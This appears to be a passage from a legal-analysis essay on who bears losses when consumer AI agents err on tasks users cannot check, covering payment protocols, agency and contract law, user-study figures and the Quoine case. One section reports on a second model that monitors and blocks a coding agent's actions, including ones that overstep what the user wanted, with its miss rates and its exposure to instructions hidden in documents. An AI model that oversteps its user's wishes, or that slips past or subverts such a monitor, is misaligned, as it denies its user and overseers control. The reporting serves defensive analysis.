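# Liability when consumers give AI agents tasks they cannot check

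## The parties, the tasks and three example losses

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a user, such as buying, paying or filing, without the user approving each step. The user, here always a consumer, states a goal in ordinary words, and the software works out the steps and runs other programs to complete them. This definition excludes chatbots that only answer questions and autopay, which follows a rule the customer set in advance. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade group for American retail banks, gives the typical example of telling an agent to find and buy the best laptop under $500 for a thirteen-year-old.

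Liability is the legal duty to compensate someone for a loss. When an AI agent makes an expensive mistake, the user usually bears the loss first, and the law then determines whether the user can pass it to someone else. That is hard to decide, partly because several companies contributed to the result and partly because the user often had no practical way to tell that the result was wrong. Few cases on liability for AI have reached the courts, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, a summary of the English position by the law firm Burges Salmon. Most of the answers therefore have to come from older law on contracts, payments, consumer protection and defective products.

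### One purchase, from instruction to payment

A delegated purchase involves up to five parties. The user gives the task. The developer trains the underlying model, and the provider offers the agent to the user; sometimes one company does both. The platform is the bank, card network or marketplace through which the agent acts. The counterparty is the seller or payee.

OpenAI is both the developer and the provider of ChatGPT Wallet, a payment service it launched in the United States on November 13, 2026. A user who wants running shoes, for example, adds a card once and asks the agent for the shoes. While the agent searches, the provider has the most control, since its software interprets the request and selects what the user sees. The user usually sees only the shoes the agent picked, and the seller sees an order. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe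 and easy to use’*, sellers keep control of pricing, delivery, returns and customer service. They can also refuse to deal with agents. Amazon stops agents from buying on its site, and United Airlines announced in November 2026 that it would block them from booking tickets.

Before payment, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves the purchase with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan, which creates a record of what they allowed. The card network then issues a token, a stand-in card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the seller handles the real card details. Fraud systems can still block the payment, sometimes because they mistake a legitimate agent for a thief. The service began with subscribers to one paid plan, but OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week.

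When different companies run the agent, the shop and the payment, they need a common format for recording the order and the user's approval. Google announced one such format, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in 2025. Under AP2, the seller signs the cart to signal that it will fulfill the order. The user's signed approval becomes a "Checkout Mandate", a record that names the goods and goes to the seller as evidence in case of a dispute. A separate "Payment Mandate" can go to the card network and the bank that issued the card. The technical specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires the approval screen to run on ordinary, predictable code rather than a language model. This is relevant to blame because a user who approves a cart on such a screen has good reason to trust that it shows what is in the cart.

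The user may also be absent when the purchase happens. OpenAI expects people eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. AP2 already has a procedure for this, in which the agent repeats the task back and the user approves a list of conditions. In one of AP2's examples, the user asks for two concert tickets near the main stage for no more than $1,000. When the agent finds something that seems to fit, it signs the order with its own digital key. The seller checks the order against the conditions on the goods, and the company that supplies the payment credentials checks it against the conditions on the payment. A seller who doubts that the order fits can require the user to come back and confirm it.

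The weak point comes before any of these checks, when the agent determines what the user wants and drafts the conditions. AP2 does not cover how the agent determines this. Code can easily test a price cap, but it can't test "near the main stage" unless someone has defined a formula for it. And if the agent took down the wrong concert and the user approved the list without noticing, every later check will pass. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes a family trip that goes wrong in this way. The agent books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend, every payment has the user's authorization, and every seller delivers exactly what the agent ordered. A signed record is strong evidence that the user approved something, but much weaker evidence that the agent interpreted the user correctly.

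Smaller errors raise the same problem. The Consumer Bankers Association imagines a user who asks for five apples and receives five pounds, or roughly twenty apples. The user may complain to the provider, then to the seller, and will probably end up calling the bank, which saw only a payment to a grocer. Bankers at the association's 2025 symposium expected many such calls because technology companies have historically offered little customer service. They have an interest in saying so, but American payment law also directs consumers to the bank when they dispute a charge.

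### AI agents and legal agents

The word "agent" has an older meaning in law. A legal agent is a person or firm whose acts, within its authority, bind someone else, the principal. Authority is the power to act on the principal's behalf that the principal gives or appears to give. A lawyer who settles a claim for a client is a legal agent.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from a summary of American common law that courts often follow, requires both parties to agree to an agency relationship. The principal assents to the agent acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents to do so. Software cannot consent in this sense. A comment in the same Restatement, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes, states that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". An AI agent is therefore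 not a legal agent under present law, even though it may resemble one to the user.

A legal agent owes the principal loyalty, obedience, care, disclosure and confidentiality. For example, a real estate agent paid by someone other than the homebuyer must tell the buyer so and, in most American states, must stop unless the buyer consents. An AI agent owes no such duties and has no money to pay damages, so any claim has to be against a person or a company.

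The user may still be bound by the deals the software makes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted, uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person's review. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual looked at the terms. "Electronic agent" here means a piece of software, not a legal agent.

The provider's legal position is less clear. A provider is a firm, and a firm can consent to act for someone. Participants at the bankers' symposium worried that existing law does not settle when the company behind an AI agent owes its users fiduciary duties, which would require it to put their interests first. Scholars have mostly drawn ideas from agency law rather than applying its rules as they stand. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues against applying it directly and instead treats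 it as a list of harms to avoid. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists have thought hard about how to make an agent do what its user wants and no more, but much less about loyalty or the third parties the agent deals with.

### What a buyer can judge, and when

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good before paying, as with the color of a coat or the date of a flight. They can judge an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, only by using it. They cannot judge the quality of a credence good even after using it. In car repair, the usual example, the customer drives away in a working car but still does not know whether the old part had failed. Sellers of such services can overcharge or skimp with little risk that anyone notices, and a branch of market theory studies the consequences.

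An agent can turn an ordinary purchase into a credence good because the user now gets the service of choosing a laptop as well as the laptop itself. A parent can judge the laptop as easily as before, but is unlikely ever to learn that a better one was on sale elsewhere for $60 less, or that the agent skipped it because another shop pays the provider for referrals. The bankers' white paper lists referral fees and advertising among the likely sources of income for such agents, though Constantin notes that OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now. The parent could repeat the search by hand, but that would take up the time the agent was meant to save.

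That time, and the money and skill needed to find out whether the agent did the task correctly, make up the verification burden. The term also covers the duty to spend them on checking. A task is uncheckable if the user cannot judge its result before the loss occurs with a reasonable amount of time, money and skill. This class is wider than credence goods because it includes tasks whose errors come to light later. For example, a payment to the wrong account may be discovered within weeks, when the real supplier asks for its money, but the task was still uncheckable if the user had no sensible way to catch the error in time.

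Using an agent makes only some features of a purchase harder to judge. A flight's departure date is as easy to read on an agent's approval screen as on an airline's website. Some features may even become easier to judge, and a few people at the bankers' symposium thought that agents would read dense disclosures better than consumers do. Whether a consumer can check an agent's purchase therefore depends on the particular error.

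### The basic forms of liability

Contractual liability is liability that a party takes on by agreement. For a consumer, the agreement is usually the provider's terms of service, which few people read and almost nobody negotiates.

Negligence is liability for carelessness. The person claiming must show that the other side owed a duty of care, broke it and so caused the loss. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. If a defective boiler floods a kitchen, the manufacturer may have to pay however careful it was.

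Vicarious liability makes one person liable for another's wrong, as an employer is for an employee's. In English law it does not extend to software, because an AI tool is not a person, according to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement of July 2026, as summarized in Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. An employer could still be liable for an employee who uses an AI tool badly.

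Pure economic loss is lost money that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts in England and the United States are far more reluctant to compensate it in negligence than to compensate physical injury. Strict liability is even narrower. In England it covers death, personal injury and damage to private property from defective products, and Slaughter and May conclude that for AI it probably matters only where the software is part of a physical product such as a household appliance. These limits are a problem for users of AI agents, who typically complain of pure economic loss.

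### Three cases

The following cases are invented. Each is a pure economic loss, and none involves a fraudster.

In Case A, a user asks an agent to book a flight, and the agent picks the right route in the wrong month. The confirmation screen shows the date, but the user approves without noticing the mistake, and the agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $1,400. The airline has done nothing wrong and is ready to fly the passenger on the date printed on the ticket.

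In Case B, the agent prepares a tax return from the user's documents and misses a credit worth $6,000. A layperson would not spot the omission because nothing on the finished return shows that a credit is missing. The user discovers it only after the deadline to claim the credit has passed. The loss is a refund the user never received, so there is no mistaken payee or seller to approach for the money.

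In case C, the user has told the agent to pay bills as they arrive. The agent misreads an invoice and sends $4,000 from the user's bank account to a stranger instead of the supplier. The user still owes the supplier the full amount.

### The order of questions

A judge, complaints handler or user dealing with one of these losses can take the questions below in order, because an early answer may make later ones unnecessary.

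1. Could the user have checked? In case A a glance at the date would have been enough. In case B the user would have needed to know the tax rules, which is the knowledge the agent was there to supply.
2. Is the user bound by what the agent agreed? If the user in case A is not bound, the airline has no contract on which to keep the fare.
3. Can the payment be reversed? The answer depends heavily on how the money traveled, and partly on the position that each bank takes on agents, which some, JPMorgan among them, are blocking.
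4. What did the provider promise? Its advertising may have offered more than its terms of service admit.
5. Was the agent defective, or did someone build it carelessly? A single wrong result does not prove either, and the user rarely has access to the evidence that would.
6. How is the loss divided? If both the provider and the user were at fault, the law may apply comparative fault, which splits a loss among the parties by their share of the blame.

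## Working out what the user could have checked

Some errors are easier to see than others, so the first step is to identify the specific error. The next step is to work out what it would have taken to find it in time, by answering five questions.

1. Did the agent show the wrong detail? In case A the approval screen showed the date. In case B the finished return showed the credits the agent had claimed but not the one it had left out. In case C the agent showed nothing before it paid.
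2. Did the user have the skill to see the mistake? Anyone can read a date, and most people can compare two account numbers. To spot a missing tax credit, the user has to know that the credit exists and which facts qualify someone for it.
3. How long would a check have taken? This means a real check, including the time to find the documents, plus the fee if the user needed an expert.
4. Was there time before the act became final? An approval screen waits for the user, while an automatic payment may be gone within seconds. The user in case B had weeks before filing and could still have corrected the return until the deadline for the credit passed.
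5. Could the user undo the act afterwards? If a shop takes laptops back for thirty days, the user can find out about a bad choice by using the laptop. The ticket in case A was non-refundable, so the user had to find the mistake before approving it.

In case C the user chose to let payments go out without approval. The provider offered that option, and people use it to avoid looking at every bill. This weakens any argument the provider might make that the user was careless.

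### When a check is worth its cost

A check that was possible may still have cost more than it was worth. Checking pays when

cost of checking < *p* × *d* × *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent made the error, *d* is the chance that the check finds the error if it is there, and *L* is the loss the user avoids by finding it. If the user could get half the money back afterwards anyway, *L* is only the other half.

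To use invented numbers for case B, suppose the agent misses a $6,000 credit in 5% of returns like this one, and a user who spends six hours reading the tax rules has a 30% chance of noticing the error. The check is then worth 5% × 30% × $6,000, or $90, but six hours at $25 an hour cost $150. An accountant might find the error 90% of the time, which makes a review worth $270, but the accountant charges $400. A sensible user therefore files the return unchecked, even though one in twenty such users loses $6,000.

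The table compares this with the other two cases, again with invented numbers and time at $25 an hour.

| Check | Cost | *p* × *d* × *L* | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: user reads the date on the approval screen | 10 seconds, $0.07 | 5% × 90% × $1,400 = $63 | Yes |
| Case B: user studies the tax rules | 6 hours, $150 | 5% × 30% × $6,000 = $90 | No |
| Case B: accountant reviews the return | $400 fee | 5% × 90% × $6,000 = $270 | No |
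| Case C: user compares the payee's account number with the invoice, if the agent shows both | 3 minutes, $1.25 | 5% × 80% × $4,000 = $160 | Yes |

The results for cases A and C are robust. Both checks would pay even if the agent went wrong only once in a thousand times. The results for case B are not. If the agent missed the credit in more than 8.3% of returns, the user's own six hours would pay, and the accountant's fee would pay above 7.4%. An accountant may also find other mistakes in the same return, and the value of the review is the sum over all of them. The user can hardly do this calculation, because the user does not know the agent's error rate. The provider can measure it by testing the agent on thousands of returns. (Whether the provider could also have prevented the error more cheaply is a separate question.)

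The value of *p* should be the chance of error as it stood when the user decided whether to check. A judge or complaints handler sees the case after the error has happened, and may be tempted by hindsight to treat *p* as 100%. In case B, that would make six hours of reading worth $1,800 and make the user look careless.

### How often people find the error

The chance that a check succeeds, *d*, is easy to overestimate because people who have looked over work tend to believe they have checked it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills six small tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a silent error, meaning that it passed the study's automatic tests but broke one of the written requirements. The participants knew that the tests covered only the basics.

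Participants found and fixed the error in 28 of the 71 tasks that contained one (39%). The rate was 17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. When they missed it, they still rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79% of the time. A user's statement that the work "looked fine" is therefore poor evidence that the user checked it properly.

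The 30% in case B is between the rates for beginners and intermediate programmers, and it may be too high. Dissanayake's participants had some training and a written list of requirements to check against, while a taxpayer who has never heard of the credit has neither. At the beginners' rate of 17%, the user's six hours would be worth about $50.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a Microsoft Research study by Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), comes closer to ordinary consumer tasks. Twelve employees of a large technology firm used a web-browsing agent. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the twelve answers were wrong. In six runs the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of those six users noticed, but none of the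 three reached the right figure. One participant saw that the agent was not on the official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and trusted it anyway.

The researchers then designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In another test, twelve participants spotted errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident in the wrong answer. The samples are small, but the result suggests that a better screen may not make an uncheckable task checkable. A list of the credits that the agent in case B had ruled out would make the check much easier, but the user would still have to recognize the wrong entry.

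Users might learn from experience which agents to distrust, but only if they find out when an agent was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments in which people answered questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability and then discussed five of the questions with an adviser. In most conditions the adviser was an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow an always-right AI adviser 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the always-wrong adviser 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%.

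Feedback did not always protect them either. In the first experiment, with 123 students, the fifth and last question was one the student had felt unsure about. Among students whose adviser had been wrong on all four earlier questions, 61% still came to agree with it on the last. An adviser that is trying to win an argument is a harsher test than an agent that makes ordinary mistakes, so these percentages do not carry over to tax returns, but the need for feedback probably does. The taxpayer in case B files the return, gets a refund that looks normal, and has no reason to trust the agent less next year.

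Consulting an AI model can also make people surer of a wrong answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 overview of the risks of treating such models as human, describes three experiments by Shaw and Nave with 1,372 participants. Faulty AI advice made participants less accurate than people who had no AI help, while access to the AI raised confidence.

Experts also miss errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), AI help raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 71% to 83%. But when the AI was wrong, physicians who had first been right kept their answer only 65% of the time. They kept it 92% of the time when they saw no supporting source and 35% of the time when they judged that a cited source backed the AI's answer. If an accountant reviewing an AI-prepared return did no better than 65%, the review in case B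 would be worth $195 instead of $270.

The finding on citations seems to conflict with *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of earlier studies. It concludes that cited sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong answers because they make checking easier, while explanations alone can increase that reliance. Both results can be true, because a citation helps readers who open the source and find that it does not match, but misleads those who take the citation as confirmation. The review also found that general warnings that AI can make mistakes have weak and mixed effects, so small print under the agent's answer does little to raise *d*.

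### Errors that no receipt shows

Shopping agents can also choose badly, as with the laptop that was on sale elsewhere for $60 less. The receipt does not list the options the agent passed over.

To find out what drives these choices, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop for *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025). The shop displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomized the products' positions and varied the prices, ratings and labels to measure how each affected the agent's choice. They mainly tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

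All three models favored the top row, though they preferred different columns. The researchers estimate that Claude Sonnet 4 would pick a product in the bottom right corner 4.5% of the time and the same product in the middle of the top row about five times as often. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double the price without losing sales. Telling the models to ignore position barely helped. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised a product's chance of being picked from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. When one of several otherwise identical products was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 9% of the time.

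The same models made almost no mistakes when the user set a budget or named a color or brand. It is therefore useful to divide complaints by whether the user stated the condition in dispute. Breaches of explicit conditions are rarer, and the user can usually see them on the order. The biases affect whatever the user left open, which is also what the user cannot check.

A second experiment found a different bias, toward whichever offer arrived first. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built at Microsoft, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) had customers' agents order meals or hire contractors from businesses' agents. Every model they tested for this bias took the first offer between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third offer seldom or never. The bias was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, taking the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. A business could therefore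 gain more by replying quickly than by offering a better price.

Bansal and colleagues found little sign that the leading models favored businesses near the top of the search results, whereas position had strong effects in the mock shop. The setups differed, with three identical businesses in Microsoft's test and eight products in the shop. Allouah and colleagues found position effects in plain lists too, so the difference between a web page and a plain list cannot fully explain the conflicting results. How an agent treats position seems to depend on the market as well as the model.

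Both studies tested models from 2025 that newer ones have since replaced, so we don't know whether shopping agents in late 2026 still have these biases. In the mock shop, later releases missed fewer small discounts than earlier ones, so current agents may make fewer simple mistakes. There is less reason to expect that position effects will vanish. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash from its preview version to the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. A user who complains about a current agent would need a new test of that agent rather than the 2025 percentages.

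Repeating the agent's search rarely makes sense for a single purchase. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent missed an equivalent laptop for $60 less, and that a user who repeated the search would find it half the time. The check is then worth $9 on average, or about twenty minutes of the user's time, so many users will sensibly accept the possible loss.

### Does a confirmation button solve the problem?

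A confirmation screen takes a few seconds and gives the user a chance to stop before the act becomes final. It is the obvious remedy for a wrong date or total. It would not help in case B, where the user would confirm a return that looked complete.

Even for visible errors, the button works only if people read what is above it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. That does not prove that they approve without reading, since most requests probably concern harmless commands. So the company had an outside firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the firm replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to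 about 5% after fifty or more requests. Drivers who supervise partly automated cars have similar lapses in attention.

Anthropic published these results to justify removing most of the requests, and the testers were not working on their own projects. Someone about to spend $1,400 of their own money may check more carefully, and a shopper sees one approval screen while a programmer sees dozens. The same data offer some support for this, since users reject 39% of plans when Claude Code presents a whole plan for approval. People seem to engage when they have a real decision to make, and to stop reading when the same minor question keeps coming back.

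Field data also suggest that people stop approving each step as they gain experience. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a study of agent autonomy that Anthropic released in February 2026. New users of Claude Code let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at 9% of steps compared with 5%. They appear to have moved from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. That can work for code, which a programmer can often change back, but it works badly for a payment that leaves the account before the user has seen it.

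The user in case A should still have looked at the date. Even if a glance caught only 13.6% of wrong dates, it would be worth $9.52 on the numbers above and cost seven cents. But if shoppers were as inattentive as the testers, they would miss about six in seven wrong dates, so a provider whose only safeguard is the button should expect most of these errors to reach the airline.

### A second model as the checker

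Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by having a second AI model review the agent's actions. The second model lets safe actions through and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. In the experiment with the planted commands, this check blocked 89% of them. The programmer Simon Willison agreed that it was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through the other 11%.

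Real mistakes were harder to catch than planted ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an automated checker on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The checker missed 17% of them, and it wrongly blocked only 0.4% of actions in ordinary use. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. Anthropic does not present the system as a replacement for careful human review where the stakes are high.

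Consumer errors may be even harder to catch, because a ticket for the wrong month looks like any other ticket, while a command that deletes a database looks dangerous. A checker could catch the error in case A by comparing the ticket with the month in the user's request. If the user had written only "the last weekend of the holidays", the agent and the checker might both choose the same wrong dates.

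Case C depends on what the checker sees. Anthropic's checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the documents the agent has read. This keeps hostile instructions hidden in a document from influencing the checker, but it also prevents the checker from detecting whether the agent found an identifier in a document or made it up. A payment checker built this way would see $4,000 going to an account but not the invoice, so it could not detect that the account was wrong. Giving it the invoice would solve that problem but expose it to any instructions a fraudster had hidden there.

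A second model can also decide when to involve the user. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) describes a shopping agent in which a cheaper model reads the shopper's concern and the product information. If that model finds too little support for the purchase, the agent has to ask the shopper before buying. Asking only about doubtful purchases could reduce fatigue, although the user still needs the skill to answer.

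Having the second model reassure the user is riskier. In the user study *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers were correct. Those who saw another model's verdict decided quickly but relied on it too much and were less accurate. Those who saw relevant passages from the source document also worked faster than those with the full document, and judged about as well.

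A good automatic check would still prevent a lot of loss. One that caught 83% of the missed credits in case B, the same share as in Anthropic's test on real actions, would cut the chance of an uncaught error from 5% to 0.85% and the average loss per return from $300 to $51. The user's own six-hour check would then save only about $15 on average, so users who still lost $6,000 would have had even less reason to do it.

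## Deciding whether the user is bound by what the agent agreed

If nobody catches the wrong month in case A, the airline has $1,400 and an order that looks like any other. The user can try to get the fare back by arguing that the order never bound them. That argument concerns only the user and the airline. A user who loses it may still have a claim against the provider, so a judge can hold the user to the ticket without deciding that the user should ultimately bear the loss.

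American law has not settled when a consumer has authorized an AI agent to bind them, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz. Courts can treat the software as if it were a legal agent with limited authority, or as a tool whose acts are all attributed to the user.

### Reasoning from authority

Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a legal agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it to act. This authority can be express or implied. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz suggests that a command or permission setting could give an AI agent express authority, and that a user who repeatedly lets the agent handle a type of task may give it implied authority. On this approach, an agent told to book a June flight has no actual authority to buy a ticket for July.

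Apparent authority protects a counterparty who reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that the agent has authority. If a company calls someone its purchasing manager, a supplier can usually hold the company to that person's orders, even those that exceed a spending limit the supplier didn't know about. A user who gives an AI agent a card and an airline login arguably does something similar, since the airline receives an order from the user's own account. The July ticket could then bind the user even though the user never authorized it.

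A principal can also ratify an unauthorized act by knowingly accepting its benefits. A user who notices the July date and takes the flight anyway has ratified the purchase, but there is generally no ratification until the user notices the date.

These rules give workable answers about the ticket, but much of the doctrine behind them assumes an agent that can consent and owe duties, which software cannot do. It is also unclear what it would mean for a court to ask what software reasonably believed.

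The biggest practical difference between a human agent and an AI agent is that software cannot pay compensation. A human agent who exceeds their authority usually has to compensate the counterparty, because anyone who claims to act for a principal implicitly guarantees that they have authority. The principal can also sue a human agent for ignoring instructions. With an AI agent, neither side has anyone to sue unless a court treats the provider as the legal agent. A court that released the user because the AI agent lacked authority would therefore leave the loss with the airline, which did nothing wrong.

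### Treating the agent as the user's tool

The rival view is that an AI agent is an instrument, like a calculator. If a shopkeeper's calculator gives the wrong total and the shopkeeper offers that price, a customer who accepts in good faith has a contract. The Restatement takes this view of software in the same comment where it denies that a program can be a legal agent. It describes programs as instruments of the people who use them, and holds users responsible for malfunctions that nobody foresaw.

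The best argument for this view is that the airline cannot see what the user told the agent. The user chose to use an agent and could have kept the approval screen on. If sellers bore the risk of instructions they never saw, more of them would probably require confirmation of every order or refuse to deal with agents.

Unlike a calculator, however, an agent can start making different choices overnight after a model update, as happened in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop. Users cannot control or predict these changes. But this is mainly a reason for the provider to pay, and it does little to explain why an innocent airline should.

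California's AB 316 bars a related defense. Since January 1, 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz discusses the law mainly as a limit on businesses, but the word "used" could also cover consumers.

### Contracts made by software

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) mostly follows the tool view. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract without human review. An individual can also form a contract with an electronic agent by taking an action that they are free to refuse and have reason to know will complete the deal, such as pressing a "buy" button.

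Section 14 removes the objection that no human agreed to the July ticket, but it does not settle whether the user's agent acted for the user in buying it. Another provision attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' comments count what a person's electronic agent does as the person's own act. When the drafters finished the Act in 1999, they had in mind programs that followed preset rules. They foresaw that software might one day act autonomously and expected courts to adapt.

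The UN's commission on international trade law has since produced a template for newer systems, the UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has legal force only where a country enacts it. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the Model Law attributes each action to the person who uses the system to carry it out.

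Under the Model Law, a counterparty also cannot rely on an automated act if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the counterparty knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The user in case A might meet the first condition but not the second, because an airline that receives an ordinary order for July has no reason to suspect that the user did not expect it.

The European Law Institute, a body of lawyers that drafts proposals for European legislation, has written principles for consumers' "digital assistants". These principles also attribute the assistant's acts to the consumer, but the consumer keeps the usual protections of consumer law and should learn of any conflict of interest the assistant's supplier has. The usual protections would not help the user in case A, because European consumers' right to withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days does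 not cover airline tickets.

### Undoing an error under UETA

Section 10 of UETA lets consumers undo some mistaken transactions. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood give the example of a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They read section 10(2) as letting the customer reverse the purchase if the agent offered no way to prevent or correct the error. They add that 49 states have enacted UETA and that a contract cannot take this right away.

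That reading is too broad, because the text covers only an error that an individual makes while dealing with another person's electronic agent, such as a shopper who types 100 instead of 1 on a website with no review page. The shopper must also notify the seller promptly on learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them. The text does not cover a user whose own agent orders 100 mugs, because the individual has made no error.

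If the seller argues that everything the agent does counts as the user's act, the user can reply that the agent's error should count as the user's error too. That would bring the purchase within section 10(2), but it may not help the user much. The outcome would then depend on whether the shop's system offered a chance to correct the order, and most online shops show a review page before payment. If the agent clicked through that page, the seller can argue that the user had that chance through the agent. Stern and Greenwood acknowledge that these provisions are largely untested.

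Section 10(1) could matter more as payment standards spread. It applies when two parties have agreed on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it. The party that followed the procedure can avoid the effect of an error in a transmission if the other party would have caught the error by following it too. Suppose the user and the airline both use AP2, and the user's signed conditions require a June flight. An airline that skips the check and sells a July ticket would struggle to hold the user to the purchase. The check would not help if the signed conditions themselves required a July flight.

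Where section 10 does not apply, the ordinary law of mistake does. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, which Stern and Greenwood summarize, a mistaken party can undo a contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption and materially hurt that party, and if that party does not bear the risk of the mistake. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable, meaning extremely unfair.

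Their example is an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer with a conference in Paris, Texas. The French hotel would normally have no reason to know of the mistake, but it arguably would if the agent left a note on the booking about the conference in Texas. The condition about risk is also difficult for users. A court can place the risk on someone who knew that their information was limited and went ahead anyway, and a provider's warning that the agent makes mistakes might be enough to show that the user did so.

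### Quoine: when the other side's software profits

*Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in February 2020, is the best-known case on mistakes between trading programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and used its own program to quote prices there. B2C2, a trading firm, used software that placed orders on the exchange without human involvement.

In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine cut its quoting program off from outside price data, and new orders stopped appearing. Quoine's platform then wrongly classified two customers, who had borrowed to trade, as short of collateral. It automatically closed their positions by buying the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price on offer.

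Almost the only offers left came from B2C2. Its software used a fallback price of about 10 bitcoin per ether when there were too few other orders to calculate a normal price. The customers therefore paid roughly 250 times the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth around 12 bitcoin.

Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued under the exchange's terms, which made completed trades final. Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had been mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew or should have known about the mistake.

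No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority of four chose the programmer's, because B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that it did only what he had programmed it to do. They asked whether he had known, or should have known, that anyone who accepted the 10-bitcoin price would be acting under a mistake, and whether he had meant to take advantage of this. They accepted that he had set the price to protect B2C2 in unusual conditions and had not expected an error like Quoine's.

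The majority also held that the customers' mistake was of the wrong kind because it was about how the platform worked, not about a term of the contract. The customers had assumed that the platform would trade for them near the market price. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, but the court rejected a separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin in trust.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine reverse the trades. He thought the law should ask what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances. In his view, any such trader would have seen at once that a price 250 times the market rate came from a serious malfunction, and B2C2's use of a computer to trade should not change that conclusion.

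The dissent is the better guide for consumer purchases. Suppose an AI agent misreads a listing and offers $14,000 for an economy seat that normally costs $1,400, and the airline's pricing software accepts. A human ticket clerk would notice the mistake, but under the majority's test, the airline could keep the money unless its programmers had expected such errors and meant to exploit them. A seller that automated more of its sales would therefore know about fewer mistakes and could keep more of the money paid because of them.

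The majority's test still has some force. The judges considered what the programmer knew up to the moment of the contract, not just when writing the code, so a seller who learned that its software was overcharging confused agents and left it running would be at risk. The test fits deterministic software better than a pricing system that learns from data. Such a system might find by trial and error that certain agents overpay, without any programmer ever knowing. The judge who first heard the case recognized that computers with something like a mind of their own might call for different rules.

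American courts do not have to follow *Quoine*. The Restatement (Second)'s "reason to know" test and the Model Law are both closer to Mance's approach. None of these helps a user whose agent simply overpays. A laptop overpriced by $60 looks like a normal sale, and the seller can usually keep the profit.

### When the provider is the legal agent

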